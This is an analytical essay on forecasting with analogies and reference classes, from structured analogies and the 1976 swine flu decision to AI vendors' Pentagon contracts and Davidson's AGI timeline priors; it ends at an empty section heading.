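Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, designed a method for situations with only a few known parallels. They suspected that people look for an analogy that supports their forecast and then stop. For example, when American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied only on the record of Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

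*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) proposes a method in which an administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target case and recruits at least five experts. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible without considering how similar they are to the target. The expert then notes likenesses and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and says which of the target's possible outcomes it matches. The administrator, not the expert, derives the forecast by a fixed rule, taking the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating.

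Green and Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that experts would not recognize them. For each one, the experts chose among three to six possible outcomes. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 10 | 27 |
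| Athletes demanding 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee contesting the downgrading of her job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer considering new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries in dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses threatening to strike | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts did little better than guessing. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), their high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for their low-confidence ones. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts.

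However, each percentage for the experts is based on only 8 to 20 forecasts, and eight conflicts are few to generalize from. The experts were volunteers who answered an email, and Green and Armstrong did not assign them to the two methods at random. The analogies questionnaire took more work and drew fewer replies, so the people who completed it may have been keener or better informed.

Green and Armstrong counted 44 forecasts as unaided because the experts who made them had been asked for analogies but could not think of any. They point out that this slightly raised the unaided score. But in the takeover and the dam dispute, all eight unaided forecasts came from such experts. For those two conflicts, the table therefore compares experts who could think of an analogy with experts who couldn't, and the first group may simply have known more.

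We can partly correct for this with the published counts, which reduces the advantage of structured analogies but doesn't eliminate it. If we credit every forecast to the method the expert was asked to use, the accuracy of structured analogies across the eight conflicts is about 42 percent instead of 46. In the six conflicts with a genuine unaided group, it is about 43 percent, compared with about 32 percent for unaided forecasts.

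The most impressive figure is the 60 percent accuracy of experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Green and Armstrong counted the experience of people close to the expert, such as a spouse, as direct. The figure is based on only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict. Other experts who used the method were right 39 percent of the time. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), the published version of the study, also includes the 60 percent figure in its summary. The result is a good reason to look for people who have lived through similar disputes, but asking anyone else for a second analogy won't give them that experience.

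The results also support fixing the rule in advance. In 22 cases, experts made forecasts that went against their own analogies, and only 25 percent of these were right, whereas the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. Forecasting the outcome most common among the analogies was right 40 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for using the single closest analogy. A longer list is therefore not necessarily better, but the difference is too small to settle how much weight the closest case deserves.

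### Real cases and imaginary ones

Green and Armstrong also tried a much simpler method in the companion study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004). They randomly divided 52 students into two groups. One group picked the most likely outcome of each conflict. The other had to assume there were 100 similar situations and say how many would end each way. Both groups were right 33 percent of the time.

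Experts might have done better than the students. But the students also had no actual cases to count, so they could only divide up imaginary ones according to their existing opinions. Recalling real cases seems to help more. In an experiment that Green and Armstrong describe, 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take. The share who finished within their own estimate was twice as large among those who first recalled similar tasks.

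Training people to look for comparison classes, also called reference classes, may help too. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) tested a course lasting less than an hour in a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The course improved accuracy scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with forecasters who had not taken it. It also taught other techniques, such as updating a forecast when news arrives, and the study did not isolate the effect of teaching comparison classes.

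### When the question contains the answer

Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to climate change, and their work shows how someone can follow most of a careful procedure and still go wrong. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011) reports that they searched the literature and asked experts for analogies to "the alarm" over global warming. They obtained 71 and kept the 26 that met three criteria. The alarm had to rest on forecasts of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment; have been endorsed by experts, politicians and the media; and have come with calls for strong action.

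By their count, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. Governments acted in 23 of the cases, and in 20 of those their action did harm. Green predicted that the alarm over global warming would also cause harm. The manuscript is dated March 31, 2011, the day Armstrong testified about climate forecasting to a congressional subcommittee. His testimony was published as Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*. A later paper, *Forecasting global climate change* (2015), relied on the 26 analogies again.

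In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two cases he knew about: the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer, and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes. He doubted that either was comparable, because both dangers are limited in a way that melting ice caps and flooded countries are not.

Gelman also disputed the coding. Green and Armstrong had scored the radon forecast −1, their code for an effect opposite to the one predicted, which would mean that radon in homes saves lives. Gelman believed it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. They had also classed the policy on radon as harmful government intervention, although it consisted largely of advising people to test their homes. Counting radon as an accurate warning would raise the tally only from 0 to 1 in 26, but the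 coding was doubtful in both cases Gelman examined, which is a reason to check the other 24.

Gelman did not object to the three criteria or to the question put to the experts, but there are grounds to object to both. The question asked for other situations involving "widespread alarm" over predictions of serious harm. People tend to use "alarm" for a warning they think was exaggerated. They are more likely to remember a warning that proved right as a discovery, and if officials dealt with the danger early, widespread alarm may never have arisen. Much of the selection therefore happened through the wording of the question, before anyone applied the criteria, and that wording favored warnings that turned out to be false.

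A warning can also look false because people acted on it. If a government bans a chemical and the predicted deaths don't occur, a coder who compares the warning with what happened will mark it wrong. Researchers should set a rule for such cases before anyone starts coding.

Green and Armstrong's class also left out the feature that matters most. Whether the planet warms depends on how carbon dioxide affects the atmosphere, not on how politicians and journalists react to the forecast. A class more closely linked to the outcome might be physical scientists' published predictions about the effects of a measured change in the air or the oceans. This class would include predictions whether or not they had caused alarm, and its base rate might be very different.

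They did ask experts with different viewpoints for nominations. But they had already concluded that the concern about warming was the product of a political movement, so people with less at stake should have done the coding. They also published their codes, without which Gelman could not have found the error about radon. It would also be useful to see how they judged the 45 analogies they rejected.

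### Technologies that societies turned down

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Such cases might counter a claim people often make in debates about whether anyone can slow AI down, that nobody gives up a valuable technology.

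By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases that the group had investigated and 14 that it had not, including fracking, airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. The three were:

- geoengineering, which might offset global warming at a small fraction of the cost of the damage it prevents, but which scientists and activists have kept from getting much beyond the discussion stage
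- nuclear power, which Italy banned and other countries made much more expensive through regulation
- vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which researchers did not use for Covid-19 until after several vaccines had won approval

The project uses precedent more systematically than is usual in AI policy. It states its question, defines which cases qualify and publishes its list. Its researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching what others have written, which is a reasonable start but favors familiar cases.

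The main weakness is that the definition selects cases by how they ended, since a technology qualifies only if someone declined to pursue it. One sound case is enough to refute the claim that nobody ever holds back, but the list can't show how often people do, just as a list of signed treaties can't show how often negotiations succeed.

It also can't establish why they do. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms are a strong influence, especially when regulators enforce them. Norms were strong in all three cases, but they may have been just as strong in cases where someone pursued the technology anyway. The article mentions one such pursuit, the Soviet Union's secret research on biological weapons. To learn how much norms matter, AI Impacts would have to collect such cases and compare them with the others, as the invented critic should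 have done with the contracts that armies kept.

The group's biggest doubt about its own work is whether anyone who held back had much to gain by going ahead. Testing a Covid vaccine faster might have been worth billions or trillions of dollars to the world, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned much more. If most of the benefit would have gone to other people, a company that held back gave up little. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create.

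A better list would include technologies that were tempting to pursue, whether or not people pursued them. For example, a researcher could start with the technologies covered in reports by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress from 1972 to 1995. The agency chose subjects that seemed important at the time, before anyone knew which technologies people would pursue. The researcher could keep those that promised large profits and faced organized opposition, and only then find out what happened to them.

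### What to call the result

A list of three cases, or even 17, is not a reference class in Flyvbjerg's sense, and it matters what people call it. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that "outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting but has come to cover many other things, such as extending a trend, averaging the results of several methods, deferring to a survey of experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He lists one well-known model for forecasting AI as both an outside view and an inside view, because people have called it both.

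Kokotajlo recommends each of these methods in the right circumstances. He objects that they benefit from the reputation of reference class forecasting, although the evidence for it doesn't support them. He guesses that only about 20 percent of the people who say "outside view" are using a reference class. He wants everyone to drop the phrase and name the method instead.

One reviewer of the essay thinks this goes too far, since people misuse plenty of valuable words, and would rather ask speakers what they mean. Another reader thinks the two labels still mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Both replies are fair, but neither is a reason to trust a forecast just because someone calls it an outside view.

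Kokotajlo uses "analogy" only for comparisons with fewer cases or looser similarities than a reference class requires. By that standard, Morse's forecast from three reversals by the D.C. Circuit is an analogy, as is any argument from IBM alone. If a proper search finds nine comparable disputes, six of which the government won, the comparison falls somewhere between an analogy and a reference class. It is most informative to report "six of nine" and attach the list of cases.

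## Testing a chosen precedent

Often someone has already cited a precedent and a decision is due, so nobody has time to build a list of cases, but it is still possible to test the precedent. Neustadt and May, the Harvard professors who advised officials to list likenesses and differences, describe several ways to do it in *Thinking in Time* (1986). The book grew out of their course for legislators, ambassadors and military officers, and one of its main examples is the US government's 1976 attempt to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

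### Swine flu and the memory of 1918

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and most people under 50 had no natural protection. On March 10 a committee advising the Center for Disease Control (CDC) agreed that manufacturers should start making vaccine. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo recommending that the government immunize 213 million people in three months, and President Ford adopted the plan. Clinics vaccinated more than 42 million people, but the pandemic never came, and the government stopped the program in December because it feared the vaccine was causing a rare nerve disorder.

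Neustadt had already studied the decision with the physician Harvey Fineberg for an official report, published in 1978. Its chapter *Sencer Decides* reconstructs the March meeting from interviews. Most of the checks in the later book would have been useful at that meeting.

The simplest check is to separate what people know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. The committee knew that the virus had passed between soldiers. It was unclear whether the virus was still spreading anywhere or how severe it would be. In another chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg list things the planners presumed, including that one dose per person would be enough and that the program would need no new law on liability. The planners were wrong about liability, and Congress had to pass a law before the program could go ahead.

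Sorting statements this way also reveals vague estimates. Most committee members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but none argued for a number at the meeting. Sencer's memo called a pandemic "a strong possibility," which an official would hardly have read as 2 percent. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking experts for odds, because two people who give different numbers then have to explain why. They admit that many doctors think it unprofessional to give them.

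The committee considered how 1976 differed from 1918. Antibiotics would lower the death rate, and the virus had been mild when scientists last saw it, in the 1920s. The members didn't expect an exact repeat of 1918, but none was willing to argue that the virus would be mild again. Sencer listed the 1918 death toll in his memo under "Facts." CDC officials later complained that the White House had overemphasized 1918, although the emphasis began with that memo.

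A list of differences can also mislead by comparing the wrong moments. In 1965, McGeorge Bundy argued that America's position in Vietnam was unlike France's, but he used France's position in 1954, when it was close to defeat. The New York Review of Books, in its review of *Thinking in Time*, suggests he might have looked at France in 1950 or 1951, before its heaviest losses. He might also have asked whether America's position in 1968 could resemble France's in 1954, as it did.

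Neustadt and May also want officials to trace an issue's history before deciding what to do about it. In 1979 Senator Frank Church demanded that the Soviet Union withdraw a brigade from Cuba, and the Carter administration treated the troops as a new challenge without anyone asking when they had arrived. They had almost certainly been there since 1962. By the time officials worked this out, opponents of a nuclear arms treaty had used the dispute against it for months, and the Senate never approved the treaty.

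The last check comes from the March meeting. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make the committee switch from preparing to immunize everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. Nobody answered him. Neustadt and May call this "Alexander's question." In full, the question is which evidence, about what and by when, would make us change course, and to what.

One possible answer was a second outbreak of a certain size. Manufacturers had to buy eggs within weeks to make the vaccine in time, but the decision to start injecting people could have waited. Sencer put both decisions under one deadline. His staff had a serious argument against waiting. Immunity takes two weeks to develop, and air travelers could spread the virus across the country sooner. But they had made this argument in private the day before, so the committee never weighed it.

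### Checks from historical social science

Sorting, listing and asking for odds mostly help a person understand the present. Historians and political scientists use other methods to check whether the source case supports the lesson at all. The political scientist Alexander George, who warned against the danger of drawing lessons from a single case, helped develop one called process tracing. In process tracing, a researcher writes out the explanation of a case as a chain of steps and looks for evidence of each.

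In 1918, for example, the virus spread among people without immunity, made them ill and left many of them with bacterial pneumonia, which often killed them. Antibiotics treat the pneumonia but don't stop the virus from spreading. Someone who cited 1918 in 1976 to predict a pandemic could therefore ignore antibiotics, but not someone who cited it to predict the same death rate. Tracing the steps that led to the outcome is the best way to tell whether a difference affects a deciding condition, and the answer depends on the conclusion being drawn.

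Another check is to look for cases that had the same features but ended differently. People seldom do this unprompted. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* reports that they concentrate on cases where the feature and the outcome occurred together. Its example is stock analysts who see one wavy line on a price chart as a sign of resistance to further increases and another as a sign of support for them, although the two lines look essentially the same until the price moves.

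At the March meeting, one member argued that a pandemic had always followed the discovery of a new strain. He based this on three pandemics, those of 1918, 1957 and 1968, and should have asked whether other new strains had died out. Scientists could easily have missed such strains, since they mostly noticed a virus after it had made many people ill. The Fort Dix virus is now a counterexample, because no pandemic followed its discovery.

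In 2009, when another swine flu was spreading, two government scientists compared the 1918 pandemic with 14 others from the past 500 years. They found that severity varied, and that the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 did not seem to become more lethal over time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H1N1 flu* (2009). This comparison is a good way to look for counterexamples to the idea that a mild first wave precedes a deadly one, but it can't show how often a new virus causes a pandemic, because all 15 cases are pandemics.

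A precedent is also easier to judge when it leads to a different prediction from a rival precedent. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia to make it withdraw from Kosovo. American officials had Bosnia in mind, where a few weeks of bombing in 1995 had helped produce a settlement, and they were surprised when Serbia held out for 78 days. The Foreign Policy Research Institute blames their surprise on the comparison. An official who thought Serbia would fight harder for its own province than for Bosnia would have expected a longer campaign, so the first month of bombing already provided evidence about which view was better.

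The institute also recommends appointing a devil's advocate or a rival team to attack the favored view. An even better test is to have a real opponent restate the comparison, before attacking it, in words that its supporters accept as fair. An opponent who can't do this is probably attacking some other argument, and a fair restatement will often include facts that the supporters left out.

### The telephone comparison, check by check

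A critic of the AI companies' Pentagon contracts might conclude from the history of surveillance that a vendor that accepts an "any lawful use" clause will end up serving bulk domestic surveillance, as the phone companies did. Bulk surveillance here means collecting or analyzing records about huge numbers of people, most of whom are not suspected of anything. The precedent is the NSA's collection of phone records between 2001 and 2015.

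| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Phone companies gave the NSA call records in bulk | Whether any agency runs a vendor's model on bulk data about Americans | Some agency wants to |
| Agencies buy data about Americans | What most of the contracts say | The clause is what would allow it |
| Other vendors accepted the Pentagon's wording | Whether "lawful" means the law on the day of signing | The vendor would not find out, or would not object |

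MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions* reports that the other vendors accepted the wording, but much less is public about the contracts. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. Officials had blacked out large parts of many pages, and OpenAI's contract was the only one included that covered classified networks.

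Even the meaning of "lawful" is uncertain. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company meant the law as it stood at signing. Astral Codex Ten's guest writers consulted a national security lawyer, who found that reading very unusual and doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

The history of the clause weakens the presumption that surveillance was its purpose. Hegseth's January order covered all the department's AI contracts and every kind of use, from logistics to weapons. But the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's exclusion of mass surveillance since 2024, so it is fair to ask why it stopped. The critic can find part of an answer in the *New York Times* report that talks broke down over commercial bulk data.

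Tracing the mechanism does more damage to the claim.

| Step in the phone records case | Did it happen? | Would it happen with an AI vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency needed something the company had | Yes, call records | Partly, since it can buy data and choose among vendors for the analysis |
| Government lawyers read the law broadly in secret | Yes | Possibly, though agencies openly say they may use data they buy |
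| Officials asked the company for the records | Yes | Perhaps not, since the clause gives permission in advance |
| The company agreed | Some did | It already has, unless other terms or the model's refusals prevent the use |
| Outsiders learned of it only years later | Yes | Probably, on classified systems |

Each phone company received a particular request and could refuse it, at least until the government had court orders. None had signed an "any lawful use" clause, so "as the phone companies did" is wrong about the clause's role. Correcting it doesn't help the vendor much, because a company that has agreed in advance to every lawful use may never get a request that its lawyers could question.

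Three companies in the NSA Inspector General's draft report did not take part, so "will end up" is too strong even for the phone companies. But legal caution kept all three out, and an advance agreement makes that kind of obstacle less likely. The critic can reasonably reply that the clause takes away the reason these companies had for staying out.

The phone companies' record is also decent evidence that some vendor would help with a program the government called lawful, but weaker evidence that any particular vendor would. The NSA did not need every phone company to cooperate, just as the Pentagon does not need every AI model.

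A search among AI vendors finds nothing yet because the contracts are so new. Bundy's mistake with dates is easy to repeat here. The vendors of 2026 should be compared with the phone companies of 2002, when the public didn't know about the NSA program, rather than with those of 2013, after Snowden. We would expect a year without a scandal whether the critic is right or wrong.

Of the many differences between the cases, three might touch a deciding condition:

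- The government no longer depends on phone companies for data about where people go and whom they know. EFF reports that Customs and Border Protection has bought data from the online advertising industry and that immigration officers have used purchased phone data to map millions of devices. A vendor's refusal would therefore affect only the analysis.
- A model can refuse a request, and a telephone switch can't. This protects people only if the refusals stay on. The military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates," as Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found. That phrase doesn't prove an interest in surveillance, since any customer dislikes needless refusals, but it makes the difference a poor one to rely on.
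- The public knew about OpenAI's contract from the start and could react. EFF cites early reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate. Altman then called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and published new terms. Phone customers had no such chance. But customers can respond only to terms they can read, and they will not see how the Pentagon uses the model on classified networks.

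OpenAI's new terms are also the best evidence for a test between rival precedents. Suppose the Pentagon is like any buyer of office software, which wants one simple license and has no particular plan for surveillance. Its refusal of Anthropic's exclusion fits this comparison, because a buyer might reject any limit that a supplier writes. But such a buyer should be willing to adopt a limit of its own, such as a published rule against analyzing purchased data about Americans in bulk. Someone who believes the telephone comparison should predict that the Pentagon will not publish such a rule, or will leave large exceptions in it.

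So far the evidence is mixed. The Pentagon accepted wording from OpenAI that covers commercially acquired data, as one would expect from the office software comparison. But the wording prohibits only "deliberate" tracking, and EFF points out that agencies have long described surveillance of Americans as incidental.

Alexander's question is harder for the critic. She might offer to give up the forecast if an inspector general with access to the usage records finds, by the end of 2028, no bulk analysis of Americans' data under any of these contracts. If she says a clean report would only prove how well officials had hidden the program, no evidence could change her mind. The clause's defenders should answer too, perhaps by naming the kind of use that would persuade them to support a written ban.

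A Pentagon lawyer might restate the comparison this way. After an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, phone companies gave an intelligence agency records of calls but not their content. From 2006 a court approved the program, Congress renewed the underlying law more than once, and when the public objected, Congress ended the program. The critic can accept all this and add that the court heard only the government's side and that the public objected only after a leak. The two would then disagree about whether a system that took almost 14 years to correct itself had worked, which is partly a question of values.

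After these checks, the critic could defend this claim: "If an agency wants to analyze bulk data about Americans and its lawyers consider that lawful, a vendor that agreed to 'any lawful use' with no exclusions has no contractual ground to object, and the public may not find out for years." The claim keeps the best-supported part of the precedent, that "lawful" offers little protection when officials interpret it in secret, but no longer predicts that a given vendor will take part. It also doesn't apply to a vendor such as OpenAI, whose contract has an additional exclusion, until someone establishes how much that exclusion prohibits.

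### Any two cases differ

A determined critic could use the same checks to reject every precedent, because no two events are alike in all respects. A person who dislikes the conclusion has a reason to keep looking for a difference.

A difference between two cases weakens a comparison only if it involves the conditions that decided the outcome. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) gives the example of people who oppose letting Russia keep Ukrainian territory and cite the surrender of part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler in 1938. Anyone who draws this comparison is claiming that the factors that decided the outcome in 1938 are present again, and that other facts, such as Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, are unimportant. That claim may be right, but it is much harder to defend than the bare statement that this is another Munich.

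The same standard applies to anyone rejecting the precedent, who has to say which step the difference interrupts. Phone companies used copper wires and AI companies use data centers, but that difference changes no step in the table above. The fact that agencies can now buy data does change one. Supporters of the precedent should state the link between features and outcome, as Bartha requires, before they hear the objections. Otherwise they can dismiss any awkward difference as a detail.

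This reply doesn't settle every dispute. People may disagree about what decided the source case, as Ball and Bundy did about France's defeat, and then they need more history or more cases. Several modest differences can also add up. If a precedent has five steps, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of happening again, the chance that all five recur is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. That may be enough to justify a warning, but a forecaster should expect the outcome not to recur.

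### Evidence that the checks help

The evidence that such checks improve decisions is weak. Neustadt and May rely on stories about decisions whose results they already knew, including failures such as the Bay of Pigs and swine flu and successes such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Their evidence therefore suffers from selection on the outcome. A fair test would include officials who asked all the right questions and still failed, as well as those who did well without asking any.

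In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg write that Sencer and his colleagues, with 1918 in their heads, would presumably have gone ahead in any case. They say that more thought about practical problems would probably have changed the program's scope, but add that this is how it looks in "the hopeful light of hindsight." Bundy's memo is another reason for caution, because he did compare likenesses and differences, and used the comparison to defend a war.

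The most encouraging experiment tested only something similar. In the first year of the forecasting tournament they studied, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned some people to a short course on scenarios. It taught them to challenge assumptions, identify the main causes and imagine the best and worst cases. The 113 people who took it scored 11 percent better than 152 untrained forecasters and about as well as the 119 people who took a course on probability, which covered base rates.

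The scenario course also included some rules of probability, so nobody can say how much the work on assumptions contributed. The tournament measured forecasts, and a good forecast doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the fourth year, forecasts were less accurate when forecasters reported drawing on other people's perspectives, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to consult an opponent. This was only a correlation, and people may look for other views mainly when they are unsure.

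Intelligence agencies have a more formal procedure, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence in a grid, then favor the explanation with the least evidence against it. The procedure resembles the test between rival precedents, and it has performed poorly in experiments. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts to use it or not. Those trained in it skipped some of the steps, were no more accurate than the others, and made less use of base rates. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested it on 227 people and found that it did not make their probability estimates more consistent with one another.

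None of these experiments involved historical precedents in a policy dispute, so the main reasons to use the checks are that they take little effort and leave a written record. In March 1976 nobody had told Ford what would count as a reason to stop, so he had no criteria for reconsidering that summer. If a critic writes down today what an inspector general would have to find by 2028, she and everyone else can later tell whether she was wrong.

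## Combining several reference classes: a worked calculation

Several precedents may pass these checks, each from a reference class with a different base rate. Suppose a manager at an AI company is deciding whether to sell the government a model under an "any lawful use" clause. She wants to know how likely the government is to use it for bulk domestic surveillance within ten years, and three reference classes seem relevant. She can estimate a rate for each class, average the rates weighted by how relevant she thinks each class is, and then see how much the average changes when she leaves a class out.

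All the counts in this table are invented, because nobody has compiled real ones.

| Class | Cases that led to bulk surveillance | Raw share | Laplace's rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Companies that gave an intelligence agency continuing access under a secret legal opinion | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| B: Companies that sold data-analysis software to security agencies | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
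| C: Companies that sold the government general-purpose technology with no limits on use | 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.2 |

The example assumes that she wrote her inclusion rules before looking at the outcomes, and that every case is at least ten years old. A contract from 2025 can't yet count as a case without surveillance, because most of its ten years are still to come.

### Laplace's rule

The raw share for class A is based on just four companies. If the one exception had matched the other three, the share would be 100 percent, and she would have to treat surveillance as certain.

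Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a more cautious estimate in the eighteenth century. If *k* of *n* cases ended in a certain way, he estimated the chance that the next one will end the same way as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the share she would get after adding two imaginary cases, one that led to surveillance and one that didn't. For class A, the estimate is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. If all four cases had led to surveillance, it would be 0.83 instead of 1.

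The imaginary cases matter most in small classes. With 300 cases out of 400, the rule gives almost exactly the raw share.

The formula assumes that, before she looks at any cases, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Given her four cases, there is then a 90 percent chance that the true rate for class A is between 0.34 and 0.92, so 0.67 is a very rough figure. The assumption also starts her at a 50 percent chance, which is too high for most rare events and nearly doubles the rate for class C.

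### Leaving out one class at a time

She gives class A half the weight because she thinks secrecy is what allows surveillance to spread, and she considers the ordinary government purchases in class C the least relevant. Her combined estimate is

(0.5 × 0.67) + (0.3 × 0.25) + (0.2 × 0.09) = 0.43

To leave out a class, she scales up the remaining weights so they add to 1. Without class A, the weights for B and C become 0.6 and 0.4, and the estimate falls to 0.19. The estimate is 0.50 without class B and 0.51 without class C.

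Class A has this much influence because it has the largest weight and the fewest cases. Changing the outcome of one case in class A moves the combined estimate by 8 percentage points, while changing one in class C moves it by less than 1. She should therefore check the four cases in class A before the other thirty.

### When the chance is high enough to refuse

Whether a drop from 0.43 to 0.19 matters depends on what she would do at each figure. Let *F* be the loss from refusing a harmless sale, including lost revenue and useful work that the government has to do without. Let *M* be the harm from a sale that leads to bulk surveillance. If *p* is the chance of surveillance, refusing is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than her decision threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*).

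Medical researchers use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, a manager whose threshold for refusing the sale is 15 percent thinks that enabling surveillance is nearly six times as bad as turning down a harmless contract. If her threshold is 30 percent, she thinks it is a little over twice as bad.

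| Classes included | Estimate | Threshold of 15% | Threshold of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.43 | Refuse | Refuse |
| B and C | 0.19 | Refuse | Sell |
| A and C | 0.50 | Refuse | Refuse |
| A and B | 0.51 | Refuse | Refuse |

If refusing is worthwhile above 15 percent, she doesn't have to settle which classes belong, because all four combined estimates lead to the same decision. But with raw shares instead of Laplace's rule, the estimate without class A would be 0.14, just below the threshold.

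With a threshold of 30 percent, the decision depends on whether class A belongs in the calculation. She could keep it and give it less weight, but the estimate drops below the threshold once that weight falls below about 24 percent. If she thinks the class is as likely to belong as not, she might average 0.43 and 0.19 to get 0.31. She would then refuse the contract over a difference of one percentage point, and anyone who saw only the final figure would not know how close the decision was.

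She should therefore report the range along with the estimate: "43 percent, or between 19 and 51 percent depending on which class we leave out. It falls below our threshold only if we leave out the secret programs." Relying on a single class would give a wider range of answers. Someone who trusts only class A would say 67 percent, and someone who trusts only class C would say 9 percent.

People can also reasonably disagree about the threshold. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that it can vary from one patient or clinician to another. For the same reason, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) reports results for thresholds from 5 to 95 percent. In the surveillance case, a civil liberties group will probably set a lower threshold than a general would.

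*M* is the hardest quantity to estimate because it should include only what refusing would change. If another vendor would supply an equally good model, refusing prevents little surveillance, and *M* mainly reflects how much the company values not taking part. A smaller *M* raises the threshold.

### Davidson's forecast of artificial general intelligence

Davidson (2021) used a more elaborate version of this method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to estimate the chance that someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He wrote the report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

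Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned only how much effort was going into the field each year and that AGI had not arrived. If each year counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 percent chance by 2036.

He rejected this result because the rule starts from a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. It implies that in 1956 there was a 91 percent chance of AGI within a decade, which is implausibly high for such an ambitious project. He replaced the 50 percent with a much lower figure based on four reference classes.

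| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000, perhaps 1 in 300 or even 1 in 50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or more strictly 1 in 300 | Weakly |
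| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. He did not find it useful to combine the classes with a precise formula, and settled on 1 in 300 as his best guess. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is then 1 in 364 (300 plus 64), and the yearly chances add up to about 4 percent by 2036.

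The result depended heavily on his choices. His preferred range for the first-year chance, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, gave a probability of 1.5 to 9 percent by 2036. Measuring effort by researchers' work instead of calendar years raised his central figure from 4 percent to 8 percent, and measuring it by computing power raised it to 15 percent. He averaged these approaches with weights "set using intuition" and arrived at 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

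A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual explanation of the report, called the framework useless because research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success can inform estimates for later ones. Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic but thought it mattered little. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances of success in those models were within a factor of two of the chances in his own framework.

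### What has happened since

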